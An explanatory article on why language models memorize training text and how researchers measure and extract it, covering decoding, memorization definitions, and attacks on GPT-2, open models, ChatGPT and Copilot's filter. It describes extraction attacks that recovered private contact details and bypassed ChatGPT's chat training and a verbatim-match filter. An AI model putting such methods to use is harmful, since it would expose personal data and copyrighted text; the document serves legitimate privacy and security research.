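# Why language models reproduce their training text, and how to detect it

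## How a model learns to predict the next token

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on a vast collection of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. The continuation it generates is usually a new arrangement of words, but sometimes it repeats a passage from the training text exactly or almost exactly. Researchers then say that the model has memorized the passage, meaning that training stored enough of the passage in the weights for the model to regenerate it.

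In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta released for anyone to download. They prompted it with "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first characters of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which was in its training data. They supplied nothing else except chapter headings, which they inserted where the model tended to stop. The model produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page novel, scoring 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. This is an extreme case. Across 200 books and 14 models, the same team found little or no memorization of most books in most models, at least with their method.

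A model that reproduces its training text can expose names, phone numbers and addresses from the web, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026) warn in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, that an adversary can extract them. The same chapter describes test contamination, in which a model's score overstates its ability because the exam questions were in its training data. Copyright has drawn the most attention. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, and courts disagree on whether a model itself contains copies. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated copyrighted song lyrics, while an English court found the opposite about the image generator Stable Diffusion and Getty's pictures. Reproduction also raises doubts about originality, since someone else may have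 written the paragraph that a reader admires in a model's output.

In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue that models memorize text during training, and that copied output is only a symptom. The explanation therefore starts with training and with tokens, the units of text a model processes.

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of, for example, 32,000 tokens. Common words usually have their own token. Rare words are split into pieces, down to single letters if necessary, so the vocabulary covers any text.

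Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four tokens. Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the input, and runs the network again. A model that generates each token based on the tokens before it is called autoregressive.

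The rule for picking is the decoding method:

- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always produces the same output.
- Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about one time in three.
- Temperature is a number that divides the scores before softmax: a value of 0.5 lifts "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a value of 0.1 lifts it to 0.95, which is nearly greedy.
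- Top-*k* sampling discards everything except the *k* most probable tokens and draws from those.
- Beam search, which Cooper and colleagues used on *Harry Potter*, carries several candidate continuations forward at once and returns the most probable one it finds.

One-step predictions also yield a probability for a whole text. By the chain rule of probability,

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

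where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. If each word is one token, the probability of "the orange cat" is the probability of starting with "the", times the probability of "orange" after "the", times the probability of "cat" after "the orange". The chain rule makes no assumption about language. It holds for any distribution over texts, which means that a model built only to predict the next token has, in effect, assigned a probability to every possible book.

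### The training objective

Training begins with weights that predict badly. The software takes a stretch of real text and, at every position, looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The negative logarithm of that probability is the cross-entropy loss at that position. (Cross-entropy in general compares two whole distributions. Here the true one puts 1 on the actual next token and 0 on everything else, so a single term survives.) Averaged over a text that offers $T$ predictions, the loss is

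$$L = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

Suppose the next word in the text is "all", as in "So long and thanks for all". The model gave "all" a probability of 0.44, for a loss of 0.82. The loss would have been 0.01 if the probability had been 0.99, and 4.6 if it had been 0.01. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats on the next batch of text.

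Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, lowering the total loss is the same as raising the probability of the training text as a whole. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation, which means choosing the settings that make the observed data most probable. The loss depends only on the probabilities the network assigns, not on how it computes them. For example, a network can lower its loss on the last token of "The square root of 4 is 2", one of the textbook's examples, by encoding some arithmetic or by encoding that one sentence.

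During training, the model's input is always the true preceding text, even where its own prediction was wrong. This is called teacher forcing. If the model put most of its probability on "the" after "So long and thanks for", it still makes its next prediction from "So long and thanks for all". The model is therefore trained to predict the exact next token of a document from the exact wording before it. This matters for copying because anyone who later prompts the model with the opening of a training document recreates those conditions.

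Teacher forcing is useful for measurement too. A single pass of the network over an existing text gives the probability of every token in it, so Cooper and colleagues could calculate how likely a model was to produce a passage without generating any text. During generation, the model's input is its own output instead of the true text, so one different word can lead to a prefix that no training document contains. In the *Harry Potter* run, the early prompt eventually dropped out of the input, and the model was able to continue the book from text it had generated itself because that text was almost entirely correct.

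### A corpus of three sentences

A corpus small enough to count by hand shows where this objective leads. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in a chapter of the same textbook on older language models, use three sentences:

- I am Sam
- Sam I am
- I do not like green eggs and ham

In this example, each word is a token, and markers show where each sentence starts and ends. The simplest useful model is a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. Maximum likelihood has an easy solution for this model. For each token, we count how often each possible next token follows it in the training text, then divide each count by the sum of those counts.

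| Previous token | What follows it in the corpus | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | I twice, Sam once | I 2/3, Sam 1/3 |
| I | am twice, do once | am 2/3, do 1/3 |
| am | Sam once, the end once | 1/2 each |
| Sam | I once, the end once | 1/2 each |
| do, not, like, green, eggs, and, ham | only one continuation for each | 1 |

A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities at each step. For "I am Sam", this is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/9. The green eggs sentence is much longer but more probable, at 2/9, because there is only one way to continue after "do". The bigram model can also generate sentences that aren't in the corpus, but only by splicing training sentences at words they share. For example, "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham" joins two training sentences at "I" and has probability 1/18. "I like ham" has probability zero because "like" never follows "I" in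 the corpus.

Suppose the model uses all of the preceding text instead of one token. At the start of a sentence, the counts are the same as before. After an opening "I", the next token is "am" or "do" with probability 1/2 each. Every other prefix in the training sentences has exactly one continuation. Each of the three training sentences therefore gets probability 1/3 and every other sentence gets zero, so the model can only repeat its corpus. Its average training loss per token, counting the end markers, is 0.19, compared with 0.39 for the bigram model. No model can have a lower loss on these sentences.

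The effect also appears in larger collections. Jurafsky and Martin show sentences from a model that predicts each word from the previous three and was trained on the works of Shakespeare, which total 884,647 words. One of them, "It cannot be but so", comes straight from *King John*. Only a handful of words follow "It cannot be" in Shakespeare, so the model had few options.

Unlike a table of counts, a neural network uses the same weights for every prediction, so whatever training changes for one passage carries over to others that resemble it. This lets the network continue a prefix that occurs nowhere in its training data, which a pure table of full-length prefixes cannot do. Softmax also never outputs an exact zero, so no sentence is strictly impossible. The weights do not hold text the way a database does. Lemley and Cooper describe the weights' contents as statistical relationships, which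 for a memorized work are strong enough that the model could generate it.

A network is still trained on the same objective as the full-prefix table, so one flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss on its training text would repeat that text as the table does. Real networks come close to this on some passages but remain far from it on most. How close they come depends on factors including repetition in the data, the size of the model and the passage itself.

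### How per-token confidence compounds

To reproduce a passage by sampling, a model has to draw the right token at every step. By the chain rule, the probability of this is the product of the tokens' conditional probabilities. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the passage has a probability of 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 0.61. At 0.9 per token, the passage's probability is about 0.005, or one in two hundred attempts.

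| Probability of each token | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |

A model that gives each correct next token a probability of 0.9 is predicting very well by most standards, but it will produce fifty correct tokens in a row only about 0.5% of the time. To reproduce a 50-token passage verbatim in half of all attempts, it must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 0.986 (a geometric mean). A model that has learned only the general habits of English won't reach that average on ordinary prose, because the writer could have used a synonym, ended the sentence earlier, or added a clause, and the model will spread its probability over those alternatives.

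Cooper and colleagues split a famous quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, which begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy", into 25 tokens of prompt and 32 tokens of continuation. With top-*k* sampling and *k* set to 40, Llama 1 30B has a 35.2% chance of producing the continuation exactly, so about three attempts should be enough. This chance works out to roughly 97% per token. The quotation is so famous that copies of it probably occur all over the training data, so the example is weak evidence of how well the model can reproduce the rest of the novel.

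This arithmetic applies to sampling. Under greedy decoding, the correct token only has to be the most probable one at each step. If every token in a passage has a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding will reproduce the passage in full every time, but sampling will produce 50 tokens of it only about once in a hundred billion attempts. A claim that a model can output a passage therefore means little unless it specifies the decoding method.

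### Base models and assistants

Everything so far describes pre-training, the first and largest stage. The text comes mostly from the web, with books, code, encyclopedias and academic papers added. Jurafsky and Martin cite one open English corpus, Dolma, that contains three trillion tokens. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further stages, called post-training. Instruction tuning applies the same cross-entropy loss to requests paired with good responses. Preference training adjusts the weights to favor the response that people judged better in each pair. Reinforcement learning has the model generate outputs, scores them, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. It is one way to do preference training, but it also has other uses.

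If someone types half a sentence from a novel, a base model continues it, while an assistant may comment on the novel or ask what the user wants. Such a reply is poor evidence of what the assistant's weights contain. Cooper and colleagues therefore measured only models that continue the prompt, which is standard practice for tests of this kind.

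## What counts as memorized text

A language model stores memorized text in its weights, but researchers usually see only its outputs. To measure memorization, they must decide which outputs are good evidence of stored text and how closely an output must match the original. Research groups have made these choices differently, so published memorization rates can differ widely even for the same model.

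### Memorization, regurgitation and extraction

Cooper and Grimmelmann give the broadest definition. A model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Regurgitation is narrower: the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one. Extraction is narrower still, because the user sets out to get the copy and succeeds. Memorized text may never appear in any output, but regurgitated text must have been memorized first. (Computer scientists often use "extraction" for any test that draws training text out of a model, whatever the user's intention.)

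In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* gave an example of GPT-4 reproducing an article about taxi drivers. When prompted with part of the article, GPT-4 continued with a long stretch of the original in which only scattered words differed. For instance, it wrote "its yellow cabs" instead of "its signature yellow cabs". This is regurgitation, and it is also extraction if the *Times* wrote its prompts to get the copy. The *Times* does not say in its complaint whether it did.

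This definition doesn't quantify "near-exact" or "substantial", and it leaves out a writer's style and isolated facts. "By any means" includes methods that nobody has invented yet, so no experiment can prove that a model has not memorized a text.

A copy in the output isn't always evidence of memorization. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that contains the first sentence of *Harry Potter* and asks a chatbot to repeat it. A good chatbot will do this whether or not the sentence was in its training data.

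### Tests that use a prompt

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a definition of memorization aimed at private information. They call a string extractable if it is the model's most likely continuation of some prompt. An extractable string is *k*-eidetic memorized if it appears in at most *k* training documents. Since *k* counts documents and not occurrences, a password that appears fifty times on one web page has *k* = 1. Memorization is more worrying when *k* is low, because a string that appears on thousands of pages is unlikely to be a secret. The definition ignores the string's length and allows any prompt, even one that contains the string and asks the model to repeat it. The team found no simple rewording that would exclude such prompts, so they used only short prefixes.

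Discoverable extraction is stricter about the prompt. The tester gives the model the first part of a passage from the training data (the prefix) and checks whether greedy decoding produces the rest (the suffix) token for token. The prefix and suffix are usually 50 tokens each. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a shorter example. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context.

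Fifty tokens is roughly 37 words of English. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) chose this length in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* after checking how long accidental overlaps can be. They compared a large training dataset with news articles written after it was compiled and found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations. They doubled that number to be safe.

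Length matters because long matches are unlikely to be accidental. Any English writer might produce Cooper's example of a five-word match, "two cups on the table". A seven-digit phone number is also far shorter than 50 tokens, but a random guess has a one in ten million chance of being right. A 50-token minimum therefore excludes some of the short secrets that matter most for privacy.

Discoverable extraction requires the training data, which an outsider usually doesn't have. Nasr and colleagues therefore define extractable memorization as training text that an adversary without access to the training data can make the model produce. They prompted open models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, then searched the training data for any 50-token run in the output. They discarded matches with little variety, such as lists of numbers. The researchers still needed the training data to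 check the results, so the restriction on access applies only to writing the prompts.

The number of passages found this way depends on the attacker's skill and budget, so it is a lower bound. Nasr and colleagues treat discoverable extraction as the upper bound because the tester has the real prefixes. This is a reasonable rough guide, but a single greedy attempt can miss text that the model would produce under sampling.

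### Counting repeated attempts

People who use a chatbot usually get sampled output, and they can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, built a definition around this. Let *q* be the probability that one attempt produces the suffix exactly. All of *n* independent attempts fail with probability $(1-q)^n$, so at least one succeeds with probability

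$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

A passage is (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if this probability is at least *p*. Solving for *n* gives the number of attempts required:

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

If *q* is 0.01, we need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, because log 0.05 divided by log 0.99 is 298.07. With 100 attempts, the chance is 63%.

| Probability per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | For 95% | For 99.9% |
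|---|---|---|---|
| 0.352 (the *Gatsby* quotation, Llama 1 30B) | 2 | 7 | 16 |
| 0.162 | 4 | 17 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 688 |
| 0.0001 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 69,075 |

Teacher forcing gives *q* in a single pass, so nobody has to run these attempts. Hayes and colleagues checked this method by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched the formula.

The second row of the table comes from one of their examples, a passage that Pythia 12B, an open research model, saw in training. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of the suffix. At the next position the correct token was the second most likely, so greedy decoding took a different one and never returned to the original text. If it had taken the correct token there, it would have reproduced the whole suffix. Discoverable extraction therefore counts this passage as a failure, although top-*k*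 sampling reproduces it about one time in six.

Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 Enron email passages from the smaller Pythia 2.8B. With sampling and unlimited attempts, the figure rose to 9.04%. With few attempts, however, sampling did worse than greedy decoding. It needed more than 169 attempts per passage to reach 1.3% when success had to be almost certain (*p* = 0.999). The choice of definition can also change which model looks riskier. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate for every combination of *n* and *p* compared.

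Hayes and colleagues deliberately do not set fixed values for *n* and *p*. A small chance of extraction may be unacceptable for a credit card number, because a thief can check each guess elsewhere, but harmless for a stock phrase.

The formula also shows how a model can memorize text that nobody could extract by sampling. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) estimate that Llama 3.1 70B memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. They counted a passage as memorized if its probability was higher than that of any passage in a newer book by the same author, which the model couldn't have seen. This threshold was only 10⁻²¹. At that probability, a 95% chance of extracting a passage takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of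 the book could be extracted. They propose reserving "extractable memorization" for text that is too probable to be merely predictable and that someone could almost certainly extract with a realistic number of attempts.

### How close a match must be

All the tests so far can use exact matching, which is fast and rarely disputed but easy to evade. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) found that with the filter on, Copilot could still reproduce part of the GNU General Public License, a standard software licence, because its copy misspelled "redistribute" and capitalized "or". When the researchers gave French names to some variables in a famous function, Copilot completed the function with those names,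 and the filter did not block it.

Near-verbatim matching allows a limited number of differences. The usual measure is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. "Its signature yellow cabs" and "its yellow cabs" are one edit apart if we count words, and ten if we count letters and spaces. Dividing the edit distance by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. For two 50-token passages that differ by five tokens, the score is 0.9, a common cutoff. Hayes and colleagues' formula also works for near-verbatim matches if *q* is the probability of producing any sufficiently close version, though that probability is harder to calculate.

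Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU, a similarity score based on how many short word sequences two texts share. Applied to an earlier experiment that had counted only exact matches, their looser criterion as much as doubled the number of passages counted as memorized. They warn that it flags some text that wasn't memorized and misses some that was, and that a human judge might not see every match as a copy. Edit distance also treats all changes alike, so a phone number with one digit changed counts as a near match even though it is a different number.

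Semantic matching compares texts by meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used this method to look for leaked post-training data. In one case, a model generated a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same question, correct answer and working as a training example, but different wrong answers. The embedding similarity was 0.986, but the edit similarity was only 0.699, below the usual cutoff of 0.9 for a match. The team estimates that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of the data they could extract.

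Embeddings find more because rewording, reordering and changed numbers barely affect the score. For the same reason, a high score doesn't show that any particular words were copied. Two arithmetic problems written independently from the same template could score highly, and embeddings have no equivalent of the 50-token rule for ruling out coincidence. Barbero and colleagues chose their cutoff of 0.95 by hand after looking at examples, and they acknowledge that a different cutoff would change the measured rate. Their approach suits their question of whether a competitor could train on the leaked data, because a reworded problem is about as useful for training as the original. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model has copied an author's wording.

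### Leaving a text out of training

Another approach is to ask what the model would have done without the text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a text *x* as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \text{average } M(x) \text{ with } x \text{ in training} - \text{average } M(x) \text{ with } x \text{ left out}$$

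where *M* measures how well a model predicts the text. They used per-token accuracy: given the true preceding text, how often is the model's top choice the correct next token?

Two training runs differ for many random reasons, so comparing one model trained with the text to one trained without it would show little about the text's effect. Instead, the team trained 400 small models on each dataset, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. Roughly 100 models were trained on any given document and 300 were not, so the team could score every document using the same 400 models.

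A press release in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy by 65 percentage points. A stock-market report scored 0.04. A website had produced it from a template, changing only the company and the figures, so models trained without it had still been trained on many similar reports. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39), whereas in extraction tests repeated text is the easiest to extract.

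Counterfactual memorization therefore gives rare text higher scores than common text, even if the model can recite the common text perfectly. A high score also doesn't mean the model will output the passage. Training on the passage could raise the model's accuracy from 20% to 80% without the model ever getting 50 tokens in a row right.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required, as nobody is going to train a leading model hundreds of times. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that needs less computation because it leaves out a whole block of documents at once. A passage counts as memorized if a model trained on it nearly reproduces it and a model trained without it does not.

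### Overfitting and factual knowledge

A model is overfitted if it predicts its training data much better than new data. Overfitting is measured as an average, so a model can memorize particular passages without being overfitted. Even if it predicted one document in every ten thousand perfectly, its average loss would hardly change. GPT-2 was barely overfitted, with a loss only about 10% lower on its training data than on new text, but Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues found more than 600 verbatim training passages among 1,800 candidates they had selected from its output.

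Overfitting can also occur without much verbatim copying. Zhang and colleagues' models correctly predicted 48% of tokens in the news articles they had trained on and 31% in new ones. That large gap is a sign of overfitting, but a model that gets about half the tokens wrong can't reproduce a typical article verbatim.

Knowing a fact is also different from memorizing text. A model can learn that Paris is in France from thousands of differently worded sentences, then state the fact in a sentence that wasn't among them. It doesn't depend on any one of the training sentences, so leaving one out changes almost nothing.

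The distinction between general knowledge and memorized text breaks down when a fact has only one possible wording. Knowing a private phone number, for example, is the same as memorizing its digits. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with a made-up street address in San Francisco, and it added 94107, a real zip code for the city. Under their definition, whether this counts as memorization depends on how many training documents contain the code.

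### Five hard cases

The table below covers cases where the original text was in the training data and the model outputs the text described when given the opening. The two string-matching columns use a 50-token suffix. Testers who make repeated attempts, or who attack the model without the training data, obtain the output differently but can use the same criteria for a match.

| Output | Exact match | Near-verbatim match | *k*-eidetic, small *k* | Counterfactual score of the original | Embedding match |
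|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence found on thousands of pages | Yes | Yes | No | Near zero | Yes |
| Counting sequence | Yes | Yes | Only if that stretch is rare | Near zero | Yes |
| Famous one-line quotation | Too short | Too short | No | Near zero | Yes |
| Rare passage with one word changed | No | Yes | No | Can be high | Yes |
| Translation of a rare passage | No | No | No | Can be high | Probably |

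Whether the passage with one word changed counts as memorized depends on how the tester searches. An exact test doesn't count it if the change falls inside the 50-token suffix. But if the model outputs 200 tokens with one changed, at least 50 tokens in a row still match on one side of the change, and Nasr and colleagues' search would find them.

When a model outputs a translation of a training text, only semantic matching has a good chance of finding the connection, and only if the embedding model handles both languages. The counterfactual score can still be high, because it measures how well the model predicts the original wording, regardless of what the model outputs. If the translation was also in the training data, exact matching works as usual.

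The hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" is too short for the 50-token rule, even though a model may well have memorized it. An earlier study searched for unusual prompts that would make a model produce such lines, and counted a success if the prompt was shorter than the line. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues repeated the search with Llama 2 13B and found prompts for both Gretzky's line and a sentence that a basketball player spoke in 2026, years after the model was trained. The method's success with Gretzky's line is therefore not evidence that the model memorized it.

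The licence and the counting sequence get almost the same answers in the table, but for different reasons. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) classifies memorized text by how the model comes to produce it. The model recites passages that occurred many times in training, such as the licence; reconstructs those that follow a predictable pattern, such as the counting sequence; and recollects those it rarely saw. A model that has learned to count can continue a sequence it has never seen, so a correct continuation doesn't show that the sequence was in its training data. When Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested GPT-2 on passages from a dataset it was not trained on, it completed about 6% of them exactly, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size, trained on that dataset, completed 40%.

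## Extraction attacks, from single sentences to whole books

Discoverable extraction starts from a training passage that the tester already has. In an extraction attack, the attacker instead has the model generate a large amount of text, picks out the samples that look memorized, and checks whether they come from the training data. At first, checking was the slowest step because someone had to look up each sample by hand.

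### The attack on GPT-2

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked GPT-2 in 2020. OpenAI had released the model but not its training set, 40 gigabytes of web pages, so the researchers could not accidentally design the attack around text they had seen. They generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, a third of them by each of these methods:

- They gave the model no prompt except the marker that starts a document, and used top-*k* sampling with *k* set to 40. The samples were repetitive. Several hundred were copies of one streaming site's user guidelines.
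- They started at a temperature of 10 and lowered it to 1 over the first 20 tokens. The openings varied widely, but after that the model could continue a memorized passage without random words breaking it off.
- They prompted the model with 5 to 10 tokens from web pages they had collected separately.

Next they had to guess which samples were memorized. The obvious sign is low perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. Ranking samples by perplexity turned up software licences that occur thousands of times on the web, but also a lot of text like "I love you. I love you", which is easy to predict after the first few words.

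The team got better results by comparing GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text is. One such reference was zlib, a common file-compression program. It shrinks repetitive text to almost nothing but has little success with a news report or a random serial number. The score was

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\log(\text{GPT-2's perplexity on } x)}{\text{bits that zlib needs to store } x}$$

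and a low score was suspicious, because it meant that GPT-2 found the text easy and zlib did not. Two smaller versions of GPT-2 also served as references, since a smaller model has less room for memorized text. Another ranking compared each sample with a lowercase copy of itself, because a model that has memorized a headline expects its capitals. The last one used the lowest perplexity in any 50-token stretch, to catch a memorized passage surrounded by ordinary text.

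The team ranked each of three sets of samples in six ways, which produced 18 lists. They took 100 samples from the top 1,000 on each list, leaving out near-duplicates, for a total of 1,800 candidates. They searched for each candidate on Google, and OpenAI then checked the candidates against the training data. They found 604 distinct memorized examples, about a third of the candidates. The table shows how many of the 100 candidates from each list were confirmed.

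| Ranking | No prompt | Falling temperature | Web-text prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with the smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with the medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Compared with lowercase copy | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Lowest 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |

These figures measure how well the rankings work, not how often GPT-2 copies. The 604 copied samples are only 0.1% of all 600,000, but the team inspected so few samples that the true share must be higher.

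The confirmed examples included 109 news items, 79 log files and error reports, and 32 sets of contact details, half of which belonged to private individuals. One example was a string of 87 random-looking characters that appeared ten times on a single web page. The researchers recovered 1,450 lines of a program almost word for word by letting the model continue from another sample.

### Searching a corpus for copied text

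Nasr and colleagues calculated that this attack had verifiably recovered about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. Tests that prompt a model with real prefixes from its training data typically extract about 1% of it. Either the attacker's prompts were much less effective than real prefixes, or the attacks extracted much more training data than anyone had been able to verify. To find out which, the team needed to look up billions of generated tokens in training sets of up to trillions of tokens.

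They used an index called a suffix array. Here, a suffix is everything from some position to the end of the text, not the second half of a test passage. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) uses "banana" as an example. Its six suffixes in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", and the suffix array is the list of their starting positions, 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3.

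Any string that occurs in a text begins one of the text's suffixes, so we can look it up as we would in a dictionary. To find "nan", we open the list in the middle, see that "nan" comes later alphabetically, discard the first half, and repeat until we reach "nana". Each step halves the list, so searching a trillion entries takes only about 40 steps. The index also helps with counting, because suffixes that begin with the same string are next to each other. Two neighbouring entries begin with "ana", so it occurs twice.

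The drawback of these indexes is their size. The one described in *Infini-gram* (2024) takes 7 bytes per token, including the text itself, or 7 terabytes for a trillion tokens. Nasr and colleagues built a 45-terabyte suffix array for a 9-terabyte collection of public training sets and split it into 32 pieces to fit it into memory. Building the array and running all the study's searches took three weeks on one large machine.

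### What the larger search found

The team used its Wikipedia prompts to generate a billion tokens from each of nine models with public training data, and counted every 50-token run that matched that data. It then repeated the test on models whose developers had not released their training data, using the 9-terabyte collection as a substitute. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Generated tokens inside a copied run | Distinct 50-token strings |
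|---|---|---|
| *Checked against the model's own training data* | | |
| RedPajama 7B | 1.44% | 2,899,995 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.55% | 1,281,172 |
| GPT-Neo 6B | 0.22% | 591,475 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.16% | 365,479 |
| *Checked against the substitute collection* | | |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.79% | 2,934,762 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.29% | 627,719 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52% | 1,322,674 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07% | 101,585 |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.03% | 38,941 |

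The percentages are shares of what the models generated, not of what they were trained on. The last column counts different 50-token strings rather than separate passages, so a copied run of 60 tokens can add 11 to the total. Even so, the numbers are far larger than the 604 examples from GPT-2, and the researchers concluded that the earlier attacks had been limited mainly by poor checking. GPT-Neo 6B could complete 5,010 passages when given the true prefix. Random prompting also produced 1,799 of these, or 36%, plus another 618 that the prefix test had missed.

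The comparisons between models in the lower half of the table are less reliable. Mistral 7B produced 13 times as many matching strings as Falcon 7B, a model of the same size, but part of that gap could be because the substitute collection resembles Mistral's training data more closely than Falcon's. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole gap.

The ranking of models by how much training text they reproduce can also change with the amount of text generated. After a billion tokens, Pythia 1.4B had produced more distinct strings from its training data than GPT-Neo 6B. As both models generated more, Pythia increasingly repeated strings it had already produced, and GPT-Neo overtook it. A statistical extrapolation from the first billion tokens gave a lower bound of 3.6 million distinct strings for GPT-Neo 6B. The team eventually extracted more than 30 million by generating 500 times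 as much text.

ChatGPT, which then ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, at first seemed to copy very little. When the researchers adapted their usual prompts to the chat format, only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it generated were in copied runs. They then found a way past its chat training and, for $200, extracted more than 10,000 distinct training passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They checked 15,000 of these outputs for personal details such as names and phone numbers, and 16.9% contained some that also appeared in the collection. The method was specific to this model. The team gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

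The automatic search also missed a lot of copied text. It found some in 70 of 494 ChatGPT outputs, while people searching the web by hand found some in 150. The team's estimate that ChatGPT had memorized about a gigabyte of text is much less certain, because it assumes further output would follow the same curve as GPT-Neo 6B's.

A chat model's ordinary behaviour can be a misleading guide to what it has memorised. In a follow-up test, the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly. A sibling model that continues text instead of chatting, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, completed 75%.

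### Measuring one book at a time

Rates like these are averages over a huge collection, so an author can't use them to judge how much of one book a model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. But the same model had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

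Their study covers 200 books from this collection. They drew half at random and chose the rest, which included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. For each book and model, the procedure was:

1. Take the first 100 tokens of the book and split them into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.
2. Use teacher forcing to calculate the chance of generating the suffix exactly under top-*k* sampling, with *k* set to 40.
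3. Count the suffix as extracted if that chance is at least 0.1%, or one in a thousand. This requires an average probability of about 87% per token.
4. Move forward ten characters and repeat until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby*, with 270,870 characters, yields about 27,000 overlapping windows.

The windows overlap because outsiders don't know where the developer's software split the book during training. A model that can't complete a passage from one starting point may complete it easily from another a few words later.

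The results combine into a measure called coverage:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\text{characters inside at least one suffix with probability} \ge \tau}{\text{characters in the book}}$$

Suppose a text has 1,000 characters and two suffixes reach the threshold $\tau$, one spanning characters 201 to 400 and the other 301 to 500. Together they span 300 characters, counting the overlap once, so coverage is 30%.

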